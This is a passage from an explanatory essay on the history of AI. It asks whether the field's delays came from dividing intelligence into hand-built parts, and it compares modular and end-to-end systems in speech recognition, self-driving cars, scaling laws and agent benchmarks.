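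Winograd limited SHRDLU to a small world of blocks, and within it the program handled grammar, meaning and reasoning together. Earlier programs had matched key words or analysed a sentence's grammar before its meaning, and Minsky and Papert say that neither approach ever worked very well. SHRDLU used information about the blocks while it was still analysing the sentence. Part of its success therefore came from combining steps that others had thought were naturally separate.

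The program was difficult to enlarge. Minsky and Papert warned that the sample conversation used most of its vocabulary and that the program would do worse if the person changed the subject. It couldn't even discuss how a block's faces relate to its edges.

The mathematician James Lighthill gave a general reason for such limits in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), a survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He blamed much of the field's disappointment on the *combinatorial explosion*, meaning that the number of ways to group items of knowledge grows far faster than the number of items. For example, 100 facts form 161,700 groups of three, while 10,000 facts form about 167 billion, roughly a million times as many. Lighthill admired SHRDLU but observed that a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about a table top, and he expected the explosion to prevent the program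 from being extended to a much wider subject.

He found the same pattern across the field. General problem-solving programs had always disappointed on real problems. Programs did well when their designers built in detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, as with DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. His survey badly damaged British academics' confidence in AI for almost a decade.

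The combinatorial explosion is weaker evidence against dividing intelligence than it seems. If the 10,000 facts fell into 100 topics of 100 facts each, and useful combinations never crossed topics, there would be only about 16 million groups of three to consider, roughly a ten-thousandth of the earlier number. But ordinary understanding constantly crosses topics. To follow "She looked at the sky and went back for her umbrella", a reader has to combine facts about weather, umbrellas and what people want. Lighthill's evidence could therefore mean either that general programs failed because they divided their knowledge too little or that knowledge doesn't divide.

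In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, replied to Lighthill that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed many methods for reducing it. He argued that any problem solver, human or machine, needs to be able to divide a problem into weakly connected subproblems, think about them separately and combine the results. But he admitted that the inventors of the General Problem Solver (GPS) had wrongly believed that any kind of knowledge would fit their scheme, and that this belief had led to published predictions that failed.

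McCarthy also complained that AI suffered from a "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone would get a computer to do something new and publish the result, often without coherently explaining how the program worked. This makes the history hard to interpret, because a successful demonstration doesn't show which part of a program was responsible or which part would fail next.

### Hearsay-II and Harpy

A speech programme that the American military research agency DARPA funded from 1971 to 1976 comes closer to an experiment. DARPA wanted systems that would understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, misunderstand fewer than one sentence in ten, and use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. Carnegie-Mellon University built two systems with very different structures.

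*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a design made of independent programs called knowledge sources. One classified sounds, another proposed words, and another checked grammar. They communicated only through a shared store of guesses called the blackboard, and each could build on what the others had posted there. If the sound left it unclear whether someone had said "tell" or "till", evidence about the neighbouring words could help settle it. Specialists in phonetics and grammar could each write a program without knowing how the others worked.

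Harpy's builders combined most of the system's knowledge before it processed any speech. A separate program took 13 hours to build a single network of 15,000 points from the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and the rules for how neighbouring words run together. Each path through the network was one permitted sentence. To recognise speech, Harpy followed many promising paths at once and dropped those that fell well behind the best. According to *The Harpy speech recognition system*, the design followed a systematic analysis of two older Carnegie-Mellon systems, one of which stored its knowledge as procedures and the other as a network.

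Erman and colleagues reproduce the programme's final results. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows at each point, so a higher number means a harder task.

| System | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's target | 1,000 | – | Under 10% | 300 |
| Harpy | 1,011 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
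| Hearsay-II | 1,011 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (the firm BBN) | 1,097 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 1,000 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

HWIM and SDC attempted harder tasks, so their error rates are weak evidence about their structure. But Erman and colleagues consider Harpy and Hearsay-II directly comparable, since both did the same task with the same test data. Harpy made about half as many errors and needed a third of the computing. The difference in errors is less certain than it looks, because Hearsay-II's official test had only 22 sentences. Its 9% error rate came from two wrong sentences, and one more would have raised it to 14%.

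Even if the difference is real, only part of it has to do with how the systems were divided. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, suggest three causes. Harpy ran so efficiently that it could keep unlikely paths open for longer, which made it less likely to discard the right sentence early. Its rules for how words run together were better, which they call an accident of the two projects' histories. Its builders had also spent more time tuning it, partly because each test took little computing and partly because they had settled on a structure sooner.

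Hearsay-II shows how a weak part can spoil cooperation among the others. In earlier versions, the programs at every level acted on promising guesses as soon as they appeared. This did harm at the lower levels because the guesses' ratings were too unreliable. The program that proposed words from sounds found only about 75% of the words actually spoken, and it ranked those, on average, four or five places down a list with about twenty wrong ones. So the designers made the lower levels finish their work in a fixed order, and let the programs cooperate freely only on sequences of words.

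They also measured the effect of enlarging the task. In a test on 34 sentences, expanding the vocabulary from 250 words to 1,011 under the same tight grammar doubled both the error rate, from 5.9% to 11.8%, and the computing time. These increases were substantial but not explosive. Loosening the grammar raised errors more, to 20.6% with a vocabulary of only 250 words. Lighthill had written in 1972 that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted. Within four years Harpy exceeded DARPA's targets, though only for sentences that fitted a narrow grammar about retrieving documents.

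People wrote Harpy's grammar, pronunciations and joining rules as separate pieces, and it used the same program as Hearsay-II to cut speech into segments. Its builders removed most of the division from the running system but kept it in their own work, so Harpy's success doesn't show that knowledge of speech is indivisible. The approach also has limits, because the network becomes very large as the language grows more complex, and every new kind of knowledge has to fit the network's format. Erman and colleagues expected separate knowledge sources to do better on richer tasks.

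### Four explanations of the delay

At least four explanations fit some of this record, and they have different implications for programmes that compare themselves with AI.

#### Intelligence does not divide

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to the assumption that people understand the world by combining independent facts. He argued that a fact has meaning only within a situation, and that nobody can list everything that makes up a situation. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen" makes sense only to someone who realises that the pen is a child's playpen. Realising this requires knowing the usual sizes of boxes and pens and what the speaker is talking about. Dreyfus had no background in AI, but Armstrong and colleagues call his 1965 criticisms astoundingly prescient.

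Dreyfus also warned against the *first-step fallacy*, the belief that an early success must be the first step on a path that leads to the goal. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. SHRDLU is a good example, since its methods did not extend far beyond its world of blocks. But people can reliably identify the fallacy only in hindsight. In 1950 Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth organisers, described how a computer could play chess by looking ahead and scoring the positions it reached. After many improvements, that first step did lead to the defeat of the world champion in 1997.

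Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, similarly argues that researchers are wrong to treat the brain as one of Simon's near-decomposable systems and to expect to find each ability in its own component. One structure may serve several functions, and one function may be spread across many structures. The parts also evolved together and interact strongly, so there may be no correct list of them. Schierwagen concludes that researchers can't understand and duplicate a mind by taking it apart and rebuilding it.

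His argument is stronger against copying the brain than against building AI, because AI doesn't have to work like the brain. A function can also be separable even if it isn't located in one place. For example, every department of a company handles some of the information needed for payroll, but the company can still outsource payroll.

#### Intelligence divides along other lines

In the 1980s the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that his colleagues were dividing robot control systems the wrong way. They usually divided them into perception, modelling, planning and action, so a robot could do nothing until every stage worked. Brooks divided his by activity. The lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards places it had detected in the distance. Each layer connected sensors to motors by itself, so his team could test the lowest one in a real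 office before adding the next. Like Hora the watchmaker, they had something stable to build on after each stage.

Brooks's robots moved around cluttered rooms better than most earlier ones, and one collected empty drinks cans from people's desks. But nobody reached language or mathematics by adding more layers, and the interactions between layers became harder to manage as more were added. His work is good evidence that a different division suits movement, but much weaker evidence that it suits the rest of intelligence.

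Newell had made a related complaint in 1973, in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*. Experimental psychologists studied one small effect at a time and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. Newell thought many of the experiments were excellent but doubted that their answers would ever add up to an account of the mind. He wanted researchers to build single models that performed a whole task, or many tasks. Newell had helped to create GPS and had spent years dividing problems himself. But he was objecting to how scientists divided up their research, and his later models of the mind still had separate parts.

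#### The parts were harder than they looked

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie-Mellon, observed in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now called *Moravec's paradox*. Seeing feels easy because the brain is so good at it. Moravec argued that sight and movement had improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract reasoning had evolved for only a very short time.

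The Dartmouth proposers had no way of knowing this. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, computers already did calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so there was no obvious reason to expect ordinary English to be harder. By 1972 the evidence was much clearer. Lighthill reported that even printed letters had been surprisingly hard to recognise, and that robots had not achieved the eye-limb coordination an octopus can learn. Minsky and Papert thought that programs did well on puzzles but hardly approached a small child's competence on tasks involving space, time or people's desires.

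This explanation is difficult to separate from wrong division, because dividing a problem in the wrong place can make a part hard. The speech researchers Dennis Klatt and Kenneth Stevens asked experts to identify sounds from printed patterns of their frequencies. With only the patterns, the experts made errors in about a quarter of their transcription. When they could also use their knowledge of the vocabulary, grammar and meaning, they identified 96% of the words. Identifying sounds in isolation was hard even for people, because the information that would have made it easier belonged to other parts of the problem.

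#### Researchers lacked computing power and data

The Dartmouth proposers thought that computers might be too slow and small for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of those computers. The IBM 701, which one of the proposers had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes.

Moravec later argued that the vision researchers had badly underestimated their shortage of computing power. He calculated that matching the human retina alone would take about a billion instructions a second, while a typical AI program could use only about a million from the 1960s until around 1990. If he was right, the researchers had a thousandth of the power needed to match the retina, even before they tackled the harder parts of vision. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has since argued more generally that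 methods exploiting growing computing power tend to beat those relying on human knowledge.

Minsky and Papert took the opposite view in 1970. They contrasted a "power" theory, under which researchers look for faster computers and better search methods, with a "knowledge" theory, under which they look for better ways to express and organise what people know. They considered the distinction a caricature but put most of their effort into knowledge. Schierwagen also doubts that more computing power would make attempts to model the brain succeed, because he thinks the models leave out something fundamental.

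### The case for division

The people who defended dividing intelligence into parts had better arguments than AI's history of missed deadlines suggests. Simon argued that complex things which survive tend to consist of stable parts, so a mind that evolved should have them too. This gives some reason to look for parts but no way to locate them, and they are harder to find because, as Schierwagen points out, the parts of a brain evolved together.

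The neuroscientist David Marr, who worked at MIT in the 1970s, argued that if every part of a large computation depended on every other, any small improvement would require many simultaneous changes elsewhere, so evolution could hardly improve anything. His example of a part that works by itself was the use of two eyes to judge depth. In 1960 the engineer Béla Julesz made pairs of pictures that each looked like random speckles, with one patch shifted slightly in one of them. When a viewer looks at one picture with each eye, the patch appears to float at a different depth. Neither picture contains a recognisable object, so the viewer must be judging depth without first working out what is there. In 1976 Marr and Tomaso Poggio published a method for doing the same on a computer.

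This is direct evidence against the view that vision can't be divided into separate parts. It also counts against some of Minsky and Papert's conclusions, because Marr thought vision researchers should have found out how much a program could extract from the image alone before turning to knowledge about objects.

Minsky still believed that intelligence could be divided into parts, but he no longer expected the parts to be neatly separated. *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind as a very large number of simple agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. A child's ability to add a block to a tower, for instance, depends on agents for finding a block, grasping it and putting it in place. These agents compete for control and interrupt one another, and other agents have to manage the conflicts. This account is more plausible than a division into separate stages, but it helps an engineer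 much less, because identifying the agents leaves most of the work undone if most of the difficulty lies in managing thousands of them.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

We can't tell from AI's lateness alone whether hard parts or closely linked ones caused it, and the cost histories that McNerney and colleagues studied have the same limitation. Individual programs provide better evidence because their builders sometimes changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

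Chess programs, DENDRAL and depth perception each work without the rest of intelligence, so the strongest version of this explanation, that intelligence does not divide at all, is false. These examples don't rule out a weaker version, that everyday understanding doesn't divide by subject. SHRDLU supports the weaker version, and so does the difficulty of finding any sentence that draws on only one topic.

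Testing whether researchers had divided intelligence in the wrong places would require keeping the task fixed and changing the system's structure. Griffith's vision system and the comparison of Harpy with Hearsay-II come close to such a test. In both, a different structure gave better results with the same amount of computing or less. But the gains were modest. Harpy made about half as many errors as Hearsay-II with about a third of the computing, which is valuable but not nearly enough to explain a delay of decades.

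SHRDLU helps distinguish the difficulty of a component from problems in how components are connected. It received typed words and exact descriptions of its blocks, so camera or microphone errors could not have caused its limits. It still could not be extended beyond its table-top world because of the amount of knowledge a wider world requires. By contrast, the programs that named objects in MIT's vision system had trouble largely because of the input they received from earlier stages.

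One way to test whether computing power held early AI back is to ask what an old program would do on a faster machine. Chess programs improved mainly by searching more positions, and the machine that beat the world champion examined about 200 million a second. McCarthy had expected that programs would need to recognise patterns and divide positions into subproblems before they could play like masters. Chess therefore supports the view that computing power was the limit. SHRDLU doesn't, at least not directly, because on a computer a million times as fast it would only have answered questions about the same few blocks more quickly. More power would have helped with language only if researchers had also had a way to use it to acquire knowledge, and enough data to learn from. Power wasn't the limit in DARPA's speech task either, since Harpy met the target with less than a tenth of the computing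 DARPA allowed.

On this evidence, the difficulty of the parts and the shortage of computing power and data probably delayed AI more than dividing intelligence wrongly did. The dates also support this. Minsky and Papert had given up on cleanly separate parts by the end of 1970. Many other groups were still building systems in stages in the 1980s, when Brooks objected to the practice, but the laboratories that had corrected the mistake did not produce human-level AI in those years either.

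## What changed when training replaced division by hand

In the AI systems of the 1960s and 1970s, people decided what the parts were and what each part would pass to the next. In most of today's systems, training determines much of this. Engineers still choose an overall structure, but training then adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside it so that the final output is right more often. AI has improved much faster since researchers adopted this approach, which seems to confirm that dividing intelligence by hand was the mistake. Speech recognition and self-driving cars let us compare the two approaches more closely, because engineers have built each of them both ways.

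### One measure of error for every part

A pipeline is a chain of parts, each of which does its job and passes the result to the next. Engineers define the parts and interfaces in advance and usually improve each part against its own target. *End-to-end learning* adjusts all the parts together to reduce a single measure of error in the final output.

Suppose a toy system has two parts. The first multiplies its input by *a*, and the second multiplies the result by *b*. The input is 1 and the right answer is 3, but the system starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so its output is 2. If the error *E* is the square of the difference, then *E* = (*ab* − 3)² = 1. Calculus gives a slope for each number, which is how fast the error changes when that number rises a little:

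slope for *a* = 2*b*(*ab* − 3) = −4

slope for *b* = 2*a*(*ab* − 3) = −2

Both slopes are negative, so raising either number reduces the error, and raising *a* reduces it twice as fast as raising *b*. The training procedure moves each number by a small fraction of its slope. With a fraction of 0.05, *a* becomes 1.2 and *b* becomes 2.1. The output rises to 2.52, the error falls to 0.23, and the procedure repeats with new slopes.

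The slope for *a* contains *b*, so the change to the first part allows for what the second part will do with its output. In a large network, backpropagation works out these slopes from the output back through every layer. Engineers who use a design structure matrix have to know the links between parts before they start, whereas backpropagation recalculates them at every step. A cook who tastes a sauce learns only that it is too sour, but with something like backpropagation, the cook could work out from that taste how much of each ingredient to change.

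The method needs a measure of error for the whole, many examples, and parts whose output changes smoothly when their numbers change. Each attempt must also take very little time and money, because the slopes are only accurate for small changes and training may therefore take millions of steps.

### Speech recognition in four parts and in one

Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, divide the older kind of speech recogniser into four components:

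1. Feature extraction turns the sound into a list of measurements for each short slice of time.
2. The acoustic model estimates how well those measurements fit each possible sequence of words. It relies on a dictionary of pronunciations, in which "knife" is *n*, *ay*, *f*.
3. The language model estimates how likely each sequence of words is, regardless of the sound.
4. The search looks for the sequence with the highest product of the two estimates.

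Suppose a customer asks for "some ice cream". The acoustic model might score "I scream" slightly higher than "ice cream", at 0.5 against 0.4. If the language model gives "ice cream" a probability of 0.01 after "some" and "I scream" a probability of 0.00001, the products are 0.004 and 0.000005, so the system chooses "ice cream".

By Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, multiplying the two estimates ranks the sentences correctly if both are perfect. In practice neither was perfect, and engineers had improved them against different targets. The acoustic model learned to label slices of sound, often with labels that an earlier model had produced. The language model learned to predict text. People compiled the dictionary and sometimes listed pronunciations that speakers didn't use. A better score on any of these targets could leave the number of wrong words unchanged.

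An end-to-end recogniser uses one network to turn sound into letters, and learns from recordings paired with transcripts. But a transcript doesn't show which slice of sound belongs to which letter. In 2006 Alex Graves and his colleagues proposed a solution called connectionist temporal classification, which considers every possible alignment. For each slice, the network gives a probability to each letter and to a blank. To read the result, the system merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks.

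With three slices of someone saying "no", the probabilities might be:

| | n | o | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slice 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Slice 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If a dash stands for a blank, five sequences reduce to "no": nno, noo, no-, n-o and -no. Their probabilities are 0.168, 0.224, 0.064, 0.168 and 0.021, which add up to 0.645. Training changes the network to raise this total, so nobody has to label the slices or write a dictionary. The method still contains human assumptions, such as that the letters come in the same order as the sounds. It also treats each slice's output as independent of the others once the network has processed the recording, a simplification that later designs partly corrected.

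Prabhavalkar and colleagues report the best published word error rates for both kinds of system:

| Test | Four components | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Read speech, easier recordings | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Read speech, harder recordings | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Telephone conversations | 6.6% | 5.4% |

The end-to-end systems made roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer errors. But neural networks as a whole had cut errors by more than half, and researchers first used them inside the old components, keeping the same division. So letting the parts learn probably helped more than removing the boundaries between them. One of the largest gains on these tests came in 2019 from SpecAugment, which makes training recordings more varied and also improves systems with four components.

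Joint training also has drawbacks. According to Prabhavalkar and colleagues, the best end-to-end systems usually need orders of magnitude more passes through their training data, and they do poorly when recordings are scarce. A separate language model can learn from text alone, which is much more plentiful than transcribed speech. Engineers can also replace the language model when the subject changes, for example from football commentary to medical dictation.

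In *On Modular Training of Neural Acoustics-to-Word Model for LVCSR* (2018), Chen, Liu and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained one network on recordings to turn sound into phonemes and another on text to turn phonemes into words. Then they joined the networks and trained the whole on recordings. With 300 hours of telephone speech, this did significantly better than training a single network directly. Google's engineers also kept some division. Their 2021 end-to-end recogniser for the Pixel 6 phone was better than Google's 80-gigabyte cloud model, but it included a separate language model to help with rare names.

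### Self-driving cars

Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes ALVINN, an end-to-end network that steered a vehicle in 1989 using a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser range finder. It had only 29 units between its inputs and outputs. ALVINN could follow roads, but the companies that later set out to build driverless cars mostly chose pipelines with separate modules for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

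The interfaces in these pipelines discarded information. A perception module might pass the planner only a box and the label "pedestrian", when the planner could also have used the fact that the pedestrian was looking at a phone. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) points out another problem, that engineers could spend years writing rules for rare events that human drivers handle without much thought.

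In 2024, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. According to Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, says the training signal now flows from the controls all the way back to the sensor inputs. He has also said that the modular version was much easier to debug, but that Tesla found it very hard to express human values in code. For example, a driver stuck behind a delivery van has to weigh the passengers' patience against the risk of overtaking.

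Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has moved in the same direction but kept some modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dragomir Anguelov, a Waymo researcher, who points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training and says nothing about how many parts a system has. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large components:

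- a fast one that combines the sensors' data and locates objects
- a slower one, built with Google's Gemini model, that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning car
- a decoder that uses both to predict what other road users will do and to choose a path

Training sends error signals back through all three components, so they learn much of what to pass to one another. But they also output lists of objects and road features that people can read, so an engineer can test the fast component alone by checking whether it found every cyclist in a scene.

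A separate layer then checks each proposed path before the car follows it. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Waymo, calls the company's early collection of small modules "spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale, but also says the company will not run the car on a single black box. The checking layer also uses AI, so it will add less protection if it shares a weakness with the driving model.

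Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that such systems can. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, given its long head start. NVIDIA combines the two approaches in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which runs an end-to-end system alongside a classical one that adds safety limits.

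The available crash figures don't settle the dispute. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles for Tesla's taxis in Austin between July and November 2025, with safety monitors on board. That is 18 per million miles, although nine crashes are consistent with a true rate from about 8 to 34. The two articles also count different things, since Jacobs's figure for human drivers is about two police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with TechSpot's 4.06 crashes. The companies' cars differ in hardware as well as software, because Tesla's have cameras but no lidar or radar.

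Nebot and Berrio Perez think end-to-end learning is becoming the dominant commercial strategy. But many of the products they have in mind still need a human supervisor. Understanding AI suggests that both camps exaggerate their differences, citing in part Wayve's own diagram of its system, which includes a separate "safety expert" component.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern across seventy years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helped at first. Then progress levelled off, computing became much cheaper, and a more general method overtook these systems. Sutton argues that search and learning won because both keep improving as computing power grows. His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision.

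Sutton objects to building human knowledge into AI systems, not to dividing tasks. But dividing a task by hand usually builds in knowledge, since an engineer who separates perception from planning in a self-driving car assumes that driving works that way. Sutton thinks such assumptions will nearly always be too simple, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex.

His history simplifies the record. Harpy, the winner of DARPA's speech programme in the 1970s, relied on hand-written grammar and pronunciations, yet he describes the programme as a victory for statistical methods over human knowledge. He also chose cases in which general methods had already won. In most of them feedback was easy to get, because results could be checked against the outcome of a game or the transcript of a recording, so they are weak evidence about fields where each attempt takes months.

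Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity was still needed. Vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small detector across the whole picture, because people knew that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Sutton lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems keep. Brooks added that people also had to label the data and pay for the computing.

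Engineers now divide much of the work of making the model, rather than the model itself. Waymo's engineers build a simulator in which the driving model trains and a critic that finds its mistakes. They also train large models, which they use to train the smaller ones that run in the car. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe training in two phases, in which a model first imitates good human drivers and then trains on rare and dangerous situations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits separate teams for pretraining, vision, evaluation and deployment, among other work.

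These teams can divide the work of building a system, even if they can't divide what the system does, because they share a measure of error. A team with a new way of filtering text can train a small model on the result and see whether its error falls before anyone pays to train a full-sized one. A fall in error is a sign of progress, like a click on Simon's faulty safe, but it is less reliable because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

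The success of training gives only limited support to the claim that AI was late because researchers divided intelligence wrongly. Later systems also had much more data and computing power, so they differ from the earlier ones in several ways. In 1989, ALVINN had no hand-made boundary between perception and steering, yet it could do little more than follow a road. Removing the boundaries was not enough without the data and computing power that arrived decades later.

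### The Dartmouth goals in 2026

In 1955 the Dartmouth proposers hoped to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues thought that nobody had completed any of the tasks in the plan. As of October 2026, machines do much better on these tasks, though progress is uneven.

*Language* is mostly achieved. Unlike SHRDLU, current systems can talk about almost any subject, including why someone might look at the sky and go back for an umbrella. But they are still unreliable. Thirumalai, whose company depends on them, says even the best models hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements or report things that aren't there.

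*Abstraction* is partly achieved. The proposers wanted to know how artificial nerve cells could form concepts, and training now produces something like concepts. In a system Waymo researchers published in 2024, the network represents each object on the road as a list of numbers whose meaning nobody chose in advance. According to Understanding AI, some of the numbers probably separate fire trucks from tree trunks, and others probably record the position of a pedestrian's head. It is harder to tell how well such concepts work in situations unlike the training data.

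Machines can now solve many problems once reserved for humans, including some very hard ones. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in between Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, so most of the rise must reflect better performance.

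A system can score high on a test and still fail at the whole job. In *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018) warned that solving a set of test cases does not mean the problem is solved, since a robot meets conditions that the set leaves out. Progress has been slower in driving than in mathematics. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and took more than 15 years to reach 200 million driverless miles. Elon Musk said that Tesla's taxis would reach half of the American population by the end of 2025, but they did not.

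Self-improvement has begun, but its effect so far is modest. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI. This does not rule out a smaller or shorter-lived acceleration.

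AI therefore supplies two records, which differ in speed and in what they measure. The slow record consists mostly of missed promises about whole abilities. Able people promised results within a summer or a generation, and the results took most of a lifetime. The fast record consists mostly of test scores, which on one very hard test went from near zero to near perfect in 14 months. Someone who uses AI as a comparison has to say which record they mean and why.

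### Average error and single abilities

Engineers can predict some properties of a trained model well before they build it. Language models learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Their error, called the *loss*, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of one in four gives a loss of 1.39 for that word, and one in two gives 0.69.

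Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as models, data and computing power grow together. In their fit, it is proportional to

*C*^(−0.05)

where *C* is the computing power used for training. Ten times the computing therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21%. Researchers call regularities like this *scaling laws*. OpenAI used one to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models that had taken at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

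People can still misjudge how to extend a smooth curve. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional computing on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that the amount of data should grow as fast as the model. Their model, Chinchilla, did better than a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computing.

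The average also gives little information about individual cases. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average score of 62.5%. One gets worse as roads become more winding and another gets worse in fog, so a passenger can check the route or the weather before deciding whether to use them. Two others fail in no simple pattern, so a passenger could not easily tell when to avoid them.

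Abilities such as arithmetic seemed even less predictable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted it. On three-digit addition, for example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, while a larger one scored much higher. The paper listed dozens of such cases, which worried people who wanted to know what a new model could do before training it.

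Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten steps and counts only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, the chance of a right answer is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power:

| Each step right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
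| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task with many steps is marked correct only if every step is right, a steady improvement from 50% to 70% accuracy per step can appear to be almost no progress, while one from 90% to 99% can appear to be a breakthrough. GPT-3's sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual when Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match.

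This explains much, but not all, of the surprise. Someone who needs the correct total on an invoice gets no benefit from nine right digits out of ten, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the improvement behind it was gradual. A forecaster who could measure the steps would have predicted the jump, but only after working out which steps mattered.

In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues found another obstacle in multiple-choice tests, where a model's score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises that of the best wrong answer from 15% to 35%, the model goes from answering correctly to answering incorrectly. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below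 a threshold, even with gradual scoring. Some jumps may therefore not be due to scoring alone.

### A model and the software around it

A forecast of a model's abilities also has to account for the software that connects the model to a task, which engineers call a *harness*. The harness passes information to the model, carries out the actions it chooses, and controls which earlier events remain available to it. For a person playing an unfamiliar board game, the equivalent might be a notebook and a friend who moves the pieces.

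ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps available during a long game.

Nobody retrained the model between the two results, so the difference of 37 percentage points came from the software around it. OpenAI described the test as saturated, meaning it had become too easy to measure further progress. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models, because other companies' models can run under the same conditions. For someone deciding whether to use Astra, the score with the harness they will have is more relevant.

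Both scores are accurate, but each measures a model together with its software harness. Scaling laws predict the average error of the model alone. People design much of the harness by hand, dividing the job into parts such as memory, tools and checks, and no comparable law predicts how quickly they will improve it.

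## Dividing long tasks among AI agents

Engineers who build a harness can also divide a job among several copies of a model. An *AI agent* is a model whose harness lets it act over many steps towards a goal, such as fixing a fault in a program, with little or no help from a person. The effects of dividing a task are unusually easy to study with agents because, unlike building a dam, the same task can be repeated many times. A researcher can count how often one agent fails at the task, then divide it among separate agents and count the failures again.

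### How failure grows with the length of a task

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures agents by the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then gives each agent the same tasks several times. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. These horizons apply only to similar software tasks. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

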